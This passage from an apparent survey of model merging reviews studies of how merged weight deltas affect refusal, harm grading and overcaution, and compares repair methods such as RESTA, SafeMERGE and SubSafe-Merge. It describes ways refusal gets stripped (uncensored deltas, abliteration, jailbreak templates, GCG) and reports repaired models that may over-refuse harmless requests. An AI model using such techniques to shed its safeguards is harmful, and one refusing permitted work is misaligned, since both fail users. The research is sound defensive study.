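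| Yu and colleagues, Qwen1.5 14B | Chat, South-East Asian languages | WIDEN | 19.0 over the best plain merge on multilingual tests |

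## What merging does to refusal and harm recognition

Adding a mathematics delta to a chat model often leaves its refusals of harmful requests intact. Adding a delta from an uncensored model weakens those refusals, and the effect grows as the delta's coefficient rises. The ability to judge how harmful a request is may be easier to lose than refusal. In one experiment, merged models still refused more than 80% of adversarial requests but graded harm correctly less than 13% of the time. Most tests in earlier sections would not detect these losses because they measure knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following.

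### Four behaviours that change separately

A merge can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, whether it answers harmless ones, how well it recognises degrees of harm, and how truthful it is. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on refusing harmful requests but would answer no harmless ones. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) merged specialist models from five areas, including safety, but their main scores average all five, so a gain in mathematics could hide a drop in how often the merged model refuses harmful requests.

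Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, measured three of the four behaviours separately. They used direct preference optimisation to train five copies of a chat model, each for a different one or two of three aims (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), and then merged them. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. "Harmful" tests whether the model handles harmful requests safely, "harmless" tests whether it answers acceptable requests that chat models tend to refuse, and "factual" tests whether it avoids making things up. Higher scores are better on all three.

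| Method | Llama: harmful | Llama: harmless | Llama: factual | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: harmless | Mistral: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 91.16 | 26.97 | 53.50 | 78.07 | 74.68 | 62.17 |
| Averaging | 91.72 | 41.48 | 57.78 | 81.51 | 72.90 | 60.60 |
| Task arithmetic | 91.39 | 28.29 | 57.33 | 83.91 | 71.04 | 61.01 |
| TIES | 89.13 | 29.07 | 54.33 | 82.15 | 81.13 | 58.73 |
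| DARE-TIES | 92.16 | 36.88 | 56.00 | 82.28 | 81.91 | 59.28 |
| DELLA with TIES | 87.95 | 70.02 | 54.00 | 82.00 | 84.27 | 56.10 |

On Llama, the harmful-request score varied by about 4 points across methods, and the harmless-request score by more than 40. Yang and colleagues average the two into a harmlessness score. For DELLA with TIES, that average rose from 59.07 to 78.99, although the merged model handled harmful requests slightly worse than the original.

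On Mistral, the merges that used sign election answered more harmless requests but made more things up. Of the five source models, the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness may explain this. It scored 86.05 on harmless requests but only 50.60 on the factual test. If its delta was the largest, sign election would have pulled the merge towards it. Truthfulness fell much further in Song and Utiyama's equal-coefficient merges, as measured on TruthfulQA.

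### Adding a mathematics or an uncensored delta

The most systematic measurements of refusal come from SkillSafe-Bench, which Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) present in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They took the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and added to each either a mathematics delta from their own low-rank fine-tune or the delta of a publicly available uncensored version. Using four merging methods and five coefficients, they produced 120 merges. They computed both deltas by subtracting the chat model's weights, not the base model's, so the chat vector stayed at full strength and any loss of refusal came from the added delta.

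Each merged model received 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. A response counted as harmful only if two separate classifiers both flagged it. In a sample of 100 responses, this rule agreed with human labels 84 times. The table gives the harmful-response rates for task arithmetic:

| Chat model and delta | Before merging | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
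| Qwen + mathematics | 19.5% | 17.5% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen + uncensored | 19.5% | 26.8% | 32.5% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama + mathematics | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama + uncensored | 17.0% | 18.2% | 24.7% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral + mathematics | 48.3% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Mistral + uncensored | 48.3% | 50.7% | 57.8% | 59.0% | 62.7% | 65.2% |

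The mathematics delta did not raise the rate on Qwen or Llama at any coefficient. The uncensored delta raised it steadily, to 61% on Qwen and 54% on Llama, averaged over the four methods. On Mistral, both deltas raised it.

The last column describes the source models more than it describes merging. With a single delta at a coefficient of 1, task arithmetic gives

chat weights + 1 × (uncensored weights − chat weights) = uncensored weights

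so the "merge" is simply the uncensored model. The columns in between show how much refusal a blend retains. At a coefficient of 0.6, Qwen's rate had already risen by 65% of the full difference, but Llama's had risen by only 38%. A coefficient that looks tolerable on one chat model may therefore be too high on another.

Ordinary ability tests did not reveal this. At a coefficient of 0.6, the uncensored Qwen merge solved 80% of GSM8K problems and correctly answered 74% of a set of general-knowledge questions, the same as the original chat model.

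Ma and colleagues also found that passing tests with fixed prompts did not predict how well a model would withstand adversarial prompting.

### Why the mathematics merges looked safer

Mathematics training appeared to make a model refuse more harmful requests, but Ma and colleagues trace most of the improvement to scoring. Some HarmBench requests ask for copyrighted text. HarmBench normally counts a response to these requests as harmful only if it reproduces the text almost word for word, but Ma and colleagues had their two classifiers judge these responses like any others. The classifiers flagged 21% of the copyright responses, while HarmBench's own check flagged none.

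A model's harmful-response rate can therefore fall because it responds differently to copyright requests, even if it handles dangerous requests no more safely. The safest conclusion is that the mathematics delta did not visibly weaken refusal in these two models.

The same problem affects the other rows, though it can't explain all of them. In a random subset of 50 requests, 13 were about copyright. If the full set has a similar share, these requests could move the overall rate by about 26 points at most. The uncensored delta raised Qwen's rate by 41 points and Llama's by 36, so at least part of each rise must come from other kinds of request. Copyright requests could in principle account for all of Mistral's rise of about 17 points.

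### Whether the merging method matters

For any given chat model, delta and coefficient, the four methods' rates were within 3.5 points of each other. Ma and colleagues conclude that the delta, not the algorithm, determines the effect on safety. Their results support this for a single added delta, but the methods can't differ much when there is only one.

With one delta, TIES has no sign conflicts to resolve. If the linear method's two shares add up to 1, it is the same calculation as task arithmetic, so the two methods should have produced identical models. Their rates still differed by up to 2.6 points, which suggests how noisy the measurements are. The spread across all four methods was not much larger, at 3.5 points.

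The agreement shows that trimming small entries or dropping entries at random doesn't make an uncensored delta safe. At a coefficient of 1, the TIES and DARE-TIES merges on Qwen had rates of 60.8% and 60.3%, about the same as the uncensored model. The choice of method may still matter when several added deltas compete. With five deltas, Yang and colleagues found large differences between methods, although mainly on harmless requests.

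### When ordinary deltas weaken refusal

Ma and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the chat model. In their account, a strongly aligned model tolerates a harmless delta, while a weakly aligned one such as Mistral loses some of its refusals in any merge. This fits the three main models, but only Mistral among them is weakly aligned.

Their smaller tests on three more chat models gave less consistent results. Before merging, Qwen2.5 14B complied with only 8% of harmful requests, far fewer than the 7B version. Adding a mathematics delta at a coefficient of 0.6 raised that to 14%, or about 24 more harmful responses out of 400. Phi-4-mini went from 12% to 14%, and Gemma 2 9B stayed at 2%. A low starting rate therefore doesn't guarantee that adding a harmless skill will leave refusals unchanged.

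The kind of harmless training may matter too. On Qwen2.5 7B, a code delta gave a rate of 24%, which Ma and colleagues treat as unchanged from the original 20%. A delta from training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, raised the rate to 28%. This matters for language merges because many builders fine-tune their language model on general instructions before merging it. Such data may contain few examples of refusing, so adding the delta could make the model comply more readily. But the rise is modest and comes from a single fine-tune.

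How often a source model complied with harmful requests was a better guide than its label to whether merging it would weaken refusal. Ma and colleagues took several models published as uncensored or modified to refuse less, and merged each into Qwen2.5 7B at a coefficient of 0.6. On their own, three of these models complied with 61%, 63% and 68% of harmful requests, and their merges complied with 46%, 47% and 62%. A fourth complied with only 21%, about the same as ordinary Qwen, and merging it did not weaken refusal. Testing each source model on harmful requests before merging would have distinguished the fourth from the others.

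### Refusal survives while harm grading fails

Refusing a request requires only a yes-or-no decision, whereas a moderation system or a medical assistant may need to tell a mildly risky question from a dangerous one. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested whether a merge could preserve both abilities. They fully fine-tuned two copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. One learned from about 9,000 medical requests to grade harm on a scale from 0 to 3. The other learned from about 262,000 examples to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They merged the two with equal weights:

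| Model | Harm graded correctly | Adversarial requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before fine-tuning | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Harm-grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Spherical interpolation | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

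All four merges kept most of the refusal training but lost nearly all of the grading. They also refused 19% to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original Gemma. Testing only whether the merged models refused adversarial requests would have missed both problems.

The two deltas were almost orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not simply cancel each other. Choudhary and colleagues blame the difference in size, since the refusal delta was four to five times as long as the grading delta in every layer. If it is 4.5 times as long and the two are at right angles, the grading delta contributes only

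1 / (1 + 4.5²) ≈ 4.7%

of the squared length of their sum.

Size explains the TIES result well. Trimming and sign election both depend on absolute size, and the election chose the refusal delta's sign in 73.5% of conflicts. Size explains the averaging result less completely, since averaging has no election. Averaging halves both deltas, and because they are nearly orthogonal, half of the grading change remains in the merged weights. Half may not be enough for the model to grade harm, even without the refusal delta. Testing the grading delta alone at half strength would show how much of the loss comes from dilution and how much from interference.

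Picking one of the four grades at random would give 25% accuracy, yet the original Gemma scored 0.3% and the refusal model 0.8%. These models must usually have output something other than a valid grade, such as an ordinary answer or a refusal. The merged models may often have done the same. If so, their low scores show that they often fail to output a grade, but not that they can no longer distinguish serious harm from mild harm. The practical loss is the same for someone who needs the grade, though better prompting might recover some of it.

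Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the models. Gemma 3 1B has 104 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. For each model, they searched for a small set of heads that preserved its performance when they replaced the other heads' outputs with an average. The set had 76 heads for the grading model and 63 for the refusal model, with 46 in common. In the model made by averaging the two, 82% of the heads found only in the refusal set were still necessary, compared with 43% of those found only in the grading set.

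But the share of heads a merge kept doesn't closely match how it behaved. DARE-TIES kept only 5 of the 17 refusal-only heads and still refused 85.3% of adversarial requests. Every merge kept 49% to 65% of the grading model's heads but graded badly. The searches found one workable set of heads per model, and other sets might also have worked.

### The run with matched data

The refusal model had about 29 times as much training data as the grading model, which probably made its delta larger. Choudhary and colleagues therefore trained a second refusal model on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. In the second model's delta, 0.002% of entries were larger than 0.002, compared with 0.10% in the first.

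| Model, with matched data | Harm graded correctly | Adversarial requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal model | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Averaging | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| Spherical interpolation | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

No method preserved both refusal and grading. When the refusal delta shrank, grading improved only under DARE-TIES, and even there it stayed below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the delta's size was not the main cause of the poor grading. The DARE-TIES merge also refused about as many adversarial requests and answered about as many harmless ones as the original Gemma, so it seems to have lost nearly all of its refusal training.

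Choudhary and colleagues read the run as support for their explanation, because the results shifted when the delta shrank. They acknowledge that the new refusal model was also worse at refusing before any merge. The run therefore can't separate the effect of a smaller delta from the effect of weaker refusal training. Rescaling the original two deltas to the same length would separate them, but they leave that to future work.

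They also tried only equal weights. Coefficients of 0.9 for grading and 0.3 for refusal, for example, might have kept more of both. The result is good evidence that refusal can survive a merge that ruins harm grading, but it comes from one very small model and one pair of behaviours, so we can't infer much from it about how often this happens.

### Moving a chat model back towards its base

Builders often give the chat vector a coefficient λ below 1, such as the 0.4 in the Chichewa merge, to give a language delta more relative weight. The effect of λ is easiest to see with no other delta, where λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 gives the chat model.

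*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) tests intermediate strengths of the chat vector because chat training makes models overconfident. On a set of graduate-level science questions, chat training raised Gemma 3 models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy. Halfway between base and chat, Gemma 3 12B's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.533 to 0.265 on MMLU-Pro. Its accuracy was 44.1%, higher than the chat model's 39.8% and the base model's 42.4%. Weakening the chat vector therefore has benefits as well as risks, because a model that expresses less certainty when it is likely to be wrong is more honest in a useful sense.

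To measure the risks, Hu and colleagues used ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, many of them subtly hateful, and WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. A higher ToxiGen score is better, and a lower WMDP score is safer:

| λ | Gemma 3 12B: ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B: WMDP | Qwen2.5 7B: ToxiGen | Qwen2.5 7B: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
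| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

ToxiGen scores fell sharply at the first step away from the chat model. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.9 lowered Gemma's score by 28 points and Qwen's by almost 25, while Gemma's instruction-following score fell by only about one point, from 77.1% to 76.2%. A builder who checked only instruction following could easily think the model at 0.9 was almost unchanged from the chat model.

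Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of toxic output, but in their experiments it may have tested whether a model can identify hateful statements. They ran their tests with a widely used evaluation program, and *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) describes ToxiGen as a multiple-choice test of that ability. If Hu and colleagues used that version, the drop shows that the merged models became worse at recognizing harm, not that they write more hateful text.

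Even the loss of recognition may partly reflect answer habits. Gemma's score stays at 43.2 or 43.3 from λ = 0 to 0.5, which suggests that these models gave the same answer to nearly every question. If there are only two possible answers, always giving the other one would score 56.8, close to the 58 that both families scored at λ = 0.9. The chat models clearly distinguish between statements, and the merged models may have lost that ability or may only have stopped expressing it in the test's format.

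Refusal may decline more gradually. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) followed the same kind of path from Llama 2 7B to its chat version, using 80 harmful requests. With the chat model's prompt format, the harmful-response rate stayed flat for some distance around the chat model. They detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so the base model was also counted as refusing when it repeated its safety instructions. The flat stretch suggests that the chat coefficient can be lowered somewhat without increasing harmful responses, at least on Llama 2. But in the Chinese-LLaMA merge of Huang and colleagues, halving the chat vector made unsafe responses to insult prompts far more common, which suggests that it can't be lowered far.

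### Is the base model a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that these merges add no new risk. The base model is already public and has had no safety training, so they call it the "safety floor". They conclude that any merge of a base model with its chat version must be at least as safe as the base model.

The paper's scores don't support its claim that a merge can't be less safe than the base model. Every Qwen merge scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model's 60.3. On WMDP, every Gemma merge showed more hazardous knowledge than either the base model or the chat model, as did the Qwen merges from λ = 0.4 upwards. The differences are at most 2.6 points and may have little practical importance, but nothing about mixing weights guarantees that a merge will be as safe as the base model. The paper's main finding is that a merge can be more accurate than both of its parents,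 and the same could happen with dangerous knowledge.

Gemma's base model followed 19.4% of the instructions in IFEval, while the merge at λ = 0.9 followed 76.2%. If a merge follows instructions this well but refuses fewer harmful requests than the chat model, it could be more helpful to someone with harmful aims than the base model is, even if both encode the same facts. Neither ToxiGen nor WMDP measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the experiment does not test this possibility.

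The argument is stronger when applied to people determined to misuse a model. The base and chat weights are both public, and anyone can interpolate between them in minutes without a GPU. Publishing another interpolated model gives such people very little they didn't already have.

Most users, however, receive a merged model as a chatbot in place of the ordinary chat model, and will probably expect similar behaviour. The chat model is therefore the right comparison for them, and every merge scored at least 23 points below it on ToxiGen. Hu and colleagues urge developers to run thorough safety tests before using any such merge.

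## Merging methods that protect alignment

Several methods bring a merged model's harmful-response rate back down to about that of the original chat model, or below it. Some preserve almost all of the model's abilities, while others lose most of the skill the merge was meant to add. Almost none of the studies checked whether the repaired models also refuse harmless requests. The studies also don't show how well the methods work for merges that add a chat vector to a language delta from continual pretraining.

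### Safety in the search objective

A search for merge coefficients protects only what its score measures, so one way to protect alignment is to include safety in the score. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues proposed this in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), after finding that merging specialists into an aligned model without regard to safety made it less safe. They generate two sets of synthetic examples, one for safety and one for the specialist subject, and choose coefficients that do well on both. The builder has to repeat the optimisation for every new merge.

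This approach changes only the coefficients, so it can't separate a skill from a safety problem within the same delta. In a hypothetical example, an uncensored mathematics model gives 80% accuracy and a 50% harmful-response rate at a coefficient of 0.8, but 70% accuracy and a 30% harmful-response rate at 0.4. The search can pick a compromise between these results, but it can't reach 80% accuracy with a 20% harmful-response rate.

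The choice of safety examples also affects which merge scores best. One merge might handle 98% of harmful requests safely but answer only 60% of harmless ones, while another might achieve 94% and 95%. The first would score higher if only harmful requests were tested, but most users would be better off with the second.

Ma, Shi and colleagues object that Hammoud and colleagues measured safety with fixed prompts, using the classifier Llama Guard to judge the responses. Such a score can miss serious weaknesses. Gemma 2 9B with an added mathematics delta complied with 2% of plain harmful requests, but with 60% when an attacker could try six public jailbreak templates. The unmerged chat model complied with 64% under the same attack, so the merged model had inherited the weakness.

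### The chat vector as an alignment vector

A domain model with no safety training can gain safety alignment from the chat vector. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*. Their method, MergeAlign, is the familiar sum of a domain delta and the chat vector, each with a coefficient of 1. They used public medicine and finance models trained from Llama 3 8B, along with Meta's chat model. The merge takes a few minutes on one GPU and needs no safety data. For comparison, they also gave the domain models preference training with ORPO, using low-rank adapters. The safety columns show the share of responses that a classifier judged safe, on 659 prompts written to provoke harmful answers and 3,021 from the BeaverTails collection.

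| Model | Medicine tests | Safe, provoking prompts | Safe, BeaverTails | Finance tests | Safe, provoking prompts | Safe, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 58.07 | 98.78 | 99.30 | 70.84 | 98.78 | 99.30 |
| Domain model | 61.37 | 29.74 | 67.80 | 74.47 | 52.95 | 79.70 |
| Domain model + ORPO | 59.75 | 45.82 | 81.46 | 74.14 | 49.62 | 83.74 |
| Spherical interpolation | 62.20 | 92.26 | 95.46 | 73.24 | 92.41 | 96.25 |
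| Full sum | 61.33 | 98.33 | 99.67 | 74.07 | 97.87 | 99.70 |

The full sum was about as safe as the chat model and kept nearly all of the domain models' average advantage. ORPO training without adapters raised the medicine model's BeaverTails score to 89.55, still ten points below the merge's score, and lowered its medical score to 58.58.

Interpolation may have been less safe because it divides the weight between the two models, which weakens the chat vector. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that it was less safe because it changes all the parameters, but this is less likely because adding two full deltas also changes them all. They also found that coefficients below 1 reduced performance.

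Some scores fell, which the averages don't show. In finance, the score for answering questions about company reports fell from 74.42 to 67.58, while the score on one sentiment test rose from 65.56 to 74.32. The method also failed on one of the Qwen2.5 specialists. Adding the chat vector made a code model safer with little loss in performance, but it made a mathematics model worse at mathematics and less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to weight changes. An unusually large mathematics delta could also explain the result, but they don't report the delta's size.

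### RESTA: a vector for safety alone

The chat vector mixes refusal with everything else that chat training taught. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, try to isolate the safety part. Their method, RESTA, repairs a chat model that has become less safe through further fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original chat model on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers, so that it stops refusing.
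2. Subtract the copy's weights from the chat model's weights. The result is the safety vector.
3. Multiply the safety vector by a coefficient, 0.5 in their tests, and add it to the fine-tuned model.

The unsafe copy still follows instructions, so the subtraction should cancel most of what the chat vector contains besides safety. A builder can reuse the same safety vector for other fine-tunes of that chat model.

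Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B separately on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, on code and on mathematics. On CatQA, their own set of 550 harmful questions, the original chat model's harmful-response rate was 2.2%. Low-rank fine-tuning raised it to an average of 33.6%, and the safety vector lowered it to 13.2%. After full fine-tuning, the vector lowered the average from 22.2% to 4.7%. These results may overstate the benefit because the 100 questions used to build the safety vector came from CatQA. On a separate set of questions, though, the method also cut the rate after low-rank fine-tuning, from 18.2% to 5.9%.

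Adding the safety vector reduced ability only slightly. After low-rank fine-tuning, it lowered the Chinese score from 65.0 to 64.2 and the code score from 15.9 to 14.6, and left the mathematics score unchanged.

RESTA can also apply DARE to the fine-tuning delta before adding the safety vector. Bhardwaj and colleagues reason that dropping 30% of the delta's entries should reduce interference with the safety vector, though they concede that rescaling the rest may undo the benefit. On CatQA, DARE lowered the average rate by about one more percentage point after low-rank fine-tuning. On the separate set, it raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.2% after full fine-tuning. These small, mixed effects fit the earlier argument that dropping entries leaves the expected interference unchanged.

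### SafeMERGE: repairing selected layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, change only the layers that fail a test. They start with a chat model fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, and train a second set of adapters on up to 2,500 safety examples. For each layer they compute

ρ = cosine between D and VV'D

where D is the layer's fine-tuning change and V is the chat vector in that layer. Multiplying by VV' emphasises the directions that chat training changed most. If ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, they replace the layer's change with a weighted average, such as 0.8 × D + 0.2 × the safety adapter's change. On Llama 2 this affected 28 of the 64 adapted matrices.

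They compared SafeMERGE with RESTA and with mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on GSM8K and Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on questions about medical research:

| Method | Llama 3.1: GSM8K | Llama 3.1: harmful responses | Llama 2: medical questions | Llama 2: harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 73.8 | 11.3% | 55.2 | 5.0% |
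| Fine-tuned | 78.2 | 28.3% | 72.6 | 12.5% |
| Safety examples in training | 77.4 | 12.5% | 71.2 | 12.2% |
| RESTA | 74.2 | 11.9% | 57.1 | 5.8% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5 | 8.8% | 72.2 | 8.1% |

In Djuhera and colleagues' comparison, SafeMERGE kept nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning, while RESTA lost most of it. RESTA's own developers reported much better results. Djuhera and colleagues couldn't get the original harmful training data, so they used substitutes, and they tried dropping 50% to 90% of entries instead of 30%. Heavier dropping reduced ability more, while plain addition kept the ability but left the model less safe. The comparison may therefore reflect these settings more than safety vectors in general. They also chose SafeMERGE's threshold using GSM8K and the same harmful requests that appear in the results.

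The layer test cannot distinguish a change from its opposite, because reversing the sign of D also reverses VV'D and leaves ρ the same. A fine-tune that exactly undid the chat training in a layer would score as well as one that repeated it, although Djuhera and colleagues describe the test as catching changes that are orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction. The test may still work for ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics or medicine, where nobody is trying to remove refusals, but it could miss an uncensored delta.

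### LED-Merging: separating individual weights

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, select individual weights, which they call neurons. They need a small set of example questions and answers for each skill, including safety, and must compute gradients for every model:

1. **Locate.** For each weight, multiply its value by its gradient on the examples, ignore the sign, and average over the examples. A large result means that the weight matters for that skill.
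2. **Elect.** For each skill, keep only the weights that rank highly in both the base model and the fine-tuned model.
3. **Disjoin.** Drop any weight chosen for more than one skill, so that no two deltas change the same weight.

They then add the remaining changes to the base model. These are the results of merging the chat version of Mistral 7B with a mathematics model, where MATH is a set of competition problems:

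| Model | Harmful responses | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 54.8% | 50.2 | 9.7 |
| Mathematics model | 46.0% | 75.4 | 27.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 55.8% | 60.9 | 15.1 |
| TIES | 62.0% | 59.2 | 13.5 |
| LED-Merging without the third step | 63.0% | 72.9 | 23.2 |
| LED-Merging | 16.0% | 50.3 | 14.2 |

The third step cut harmful responses by 47 points but also removed nearly all the improvement on GSM8K. The finished merge solved no more of those problems than the ordinary chat model.

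Merging a code model into Llama 3 8B gave better results. LED-Merging had a harmful-response rate of 14.8%, compared with 38.0% for task arithmetic, and scored 37.8 on code, compared with 18.9. The code model alone scored 42.7. Adding a mathematics model gave a GSM8K score of 52.4, far below the 81.1 of the chat model alone.

The Mistral merge was much safer than both of its source models, which is odd. Ma, Liu and colleagues warn that a merge can look safe just because it no longer follows instructions, and they leave out the safety scores of some rival merges for that reason. Their own merge still works, as its GSM8K score shows, but it could have become more reluctant to answer in general.

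### SubSafe-Merge: removing the unsafe part of a delta

Ma, Shi and colleagues propose SubSafe-Merge to keep a skill while removing the part of its delta that affects refusal. It requires no safety data, only a public "abliterated" version of the chat model, whose weights were edited to remove the direction that refusal depends on. In each layer, the method derives the safety directions from the difference between the chat model and the abliterated one, then removes the skill delta's components along those directions.

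Projection is easy to follow with two weights. Let the safety direction be s = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let the delta be d = (−1, −3). Their dot product is

−1 × 0.6 + (−3) × 0.8 = −3

The part of d along s is therefore −3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.8, −2.4). Subtracting it leaves

(−1, −3) − (−1.8, −2.4) = (0.8, −0.6)

which is at right angles to s. The squared length has fallen from 10 to 1, so the overlap was 90%. A delta of (4, −3) has a dot product of 0 with s, and projection would leave it unchanged.

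In real models, mathematics and code deltas had an overlap of about 0.1%, while an uncensored delta had 99%. Ma, Shi and colleagues added the uncensored delta to three chat models at a coefficient of 0.6. They measured harmful responses to plain requests and under GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text to append to a request so that the model complies:

| Chat model | Version | Plain requests | Under GCG |
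|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 19.5% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary merge | 46.0% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SubSafe-Merge | 18.2% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 17.0% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary merge | 30.7% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SubSafe-Merge | 18.0% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 48.3% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary merge | 59.0% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | SubSafe-Merge | 48.0% | 66% |

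GSM8K scores stayed within two points of the ordinary merge, but removing 99% of a delta leaves almost nothing to merge. The merged model is close to the original chat model, so it should be about as safe and capable. The lower rates under GCG on Qwen and Llama are probably noise, as that test used only 50 requests. A delta that adds a useful skill while weakening refusal would be a harder test.

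Ma, Shi and colleagues also report cases where projection helped little or not at all. A different uncensored model, made by ordinary fine-tuning, had an overlap of only 0.1%. Merging it into Qwen still raised the harmful-response rate to 47%, so a low overlap doesn't mean that a delta is harmless. Projection lowered the rate only to 45%. It also didn't reverse the slight loss of safety caused by the delta from general instruction training.

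They report that SafeMERGE matched their method on plain requests, but they tested a version that removes layers that lie within the safety directions. The original SafeMERGE repairs layers that stray from the directions of chat training, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well the original works.

A builder who starts from the base model must also avoid projecting the chat vector off the safety directions, because doing so would remove the vector's refusal training, which the method is supposed to protect.

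### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

A developer can train separate models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and merge them, instead of repairing a merge afterward. The usual alternative is to train one model on all the data mixed together, but examples for one aim may then work against another. Merging needs several training runs but, as with OptiMer, lets the developer adjust the balance between the aims after training.

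Yang and colleagues compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing data, using ten preference datasets. Their merging method, RESM, scored 2% to 5% higher than data mixing and 1% to 3% higher than earlier merging methods.

RESM splits each layer's delta into components and makes the components from different models orthogonal before adding them. It gives more weight to models with many changes that are more than three standard deviations above the average for their row. Yang and colleagues argue that small changes mostly reflect noise in the human preferences, and that this noise builds up with each model added to the merge.

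The number of components it keeps is meant to vary by layer:

components kept = layer width × (0.2 + 0.6 × share of entries smaller than 0.1)

Fine-tuning rarely changes a weight by as much as 0.01, so nearly every entry in the deltas should count as small. Unless the program rescales the deltas first, this rule keeps about 80% of the components in every layer, and the adjustment can't explain much of the gain.

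### Languages other than English

The MergeAlign experiments are closest to an ordinary chat-vector merge, but they used domain models and English tests. SafeMERGE and SubSafe-Merge repaired chat models fine-tuned for English skills, and Ma, Liu and colleagues leave multilingual merging to future work. Only the RESTA study tested both language training and harmful questions in other languages. It used instruction fine-tuning on a chat model, which probably produces a much smaller delta than continual pretraining.

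Bhardwaj and colleagues translated CatQA into Vietnamese and Chinese and had speakers of each language correct the translations. These are the harmful-response rates for Llama 2 with low-rank fine-tuning on Chinese instructions:

| Model | English questions | Vietnamese questions | Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.2% | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuned on Chinese | 36.0% | 53.4% | 55.7% |
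| Fine-tuned + safety vector | 15.0% | 25.3% | 38.9% |

The safety vector undid 62% of the damage in English but only 42% in Chinese, the language the model had just learned. An English test would have understated the remaining risk to Chinese speakers. The vector may have worked less well in Chinese because it came from English questions, though it did well in Vietnamese.

A safety vector might still help with the problem that Huang and colleagues met, where halving the chat vector restored Chinese answers but weakened refusal. A builder could try

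base + 0.5 × chat vector + language delta + γ × safety vector

where γ is the safety vector's own coefficient. This might restore refusals without bringing back the habit of answering in English. It remains to be tested, and the results above suggest making the safety vector from questions in the target language.

### Do the repaired models refuse more of everything?

The main results for MergeAlign, RESTA, SafeMERGE, LED-Merging and SubSafe-Merge don't include tests on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Some of the improvement in safety may therefore come from the merged models being more cautious in general. Stable scores in mathematics or medicine don't rule this out, because those questions rarely resemble harmful ones.

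In an example from Thakkar and colleagues, the unsafe domain model gave instructions for making a walkway slippery, while the merged model replied that this is generally not recommended because people could fall. The researchers count the merged model's reply as a success, but someone building a film set or testing the grip of shoes might disagree.

*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) reports that existing merging methods do not resolve the conflict between safety and excessive refusal. The results from Yang and colleagues described in the previous section are more hopeful, since some of their merged models answered more harmless requests without becoming much less safe on harmful ones. Their source models included some trained to be helpful, whereas RESTA and SafeMERGE add only changes meant to improve safety.

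## Community-built merges and their behaviour

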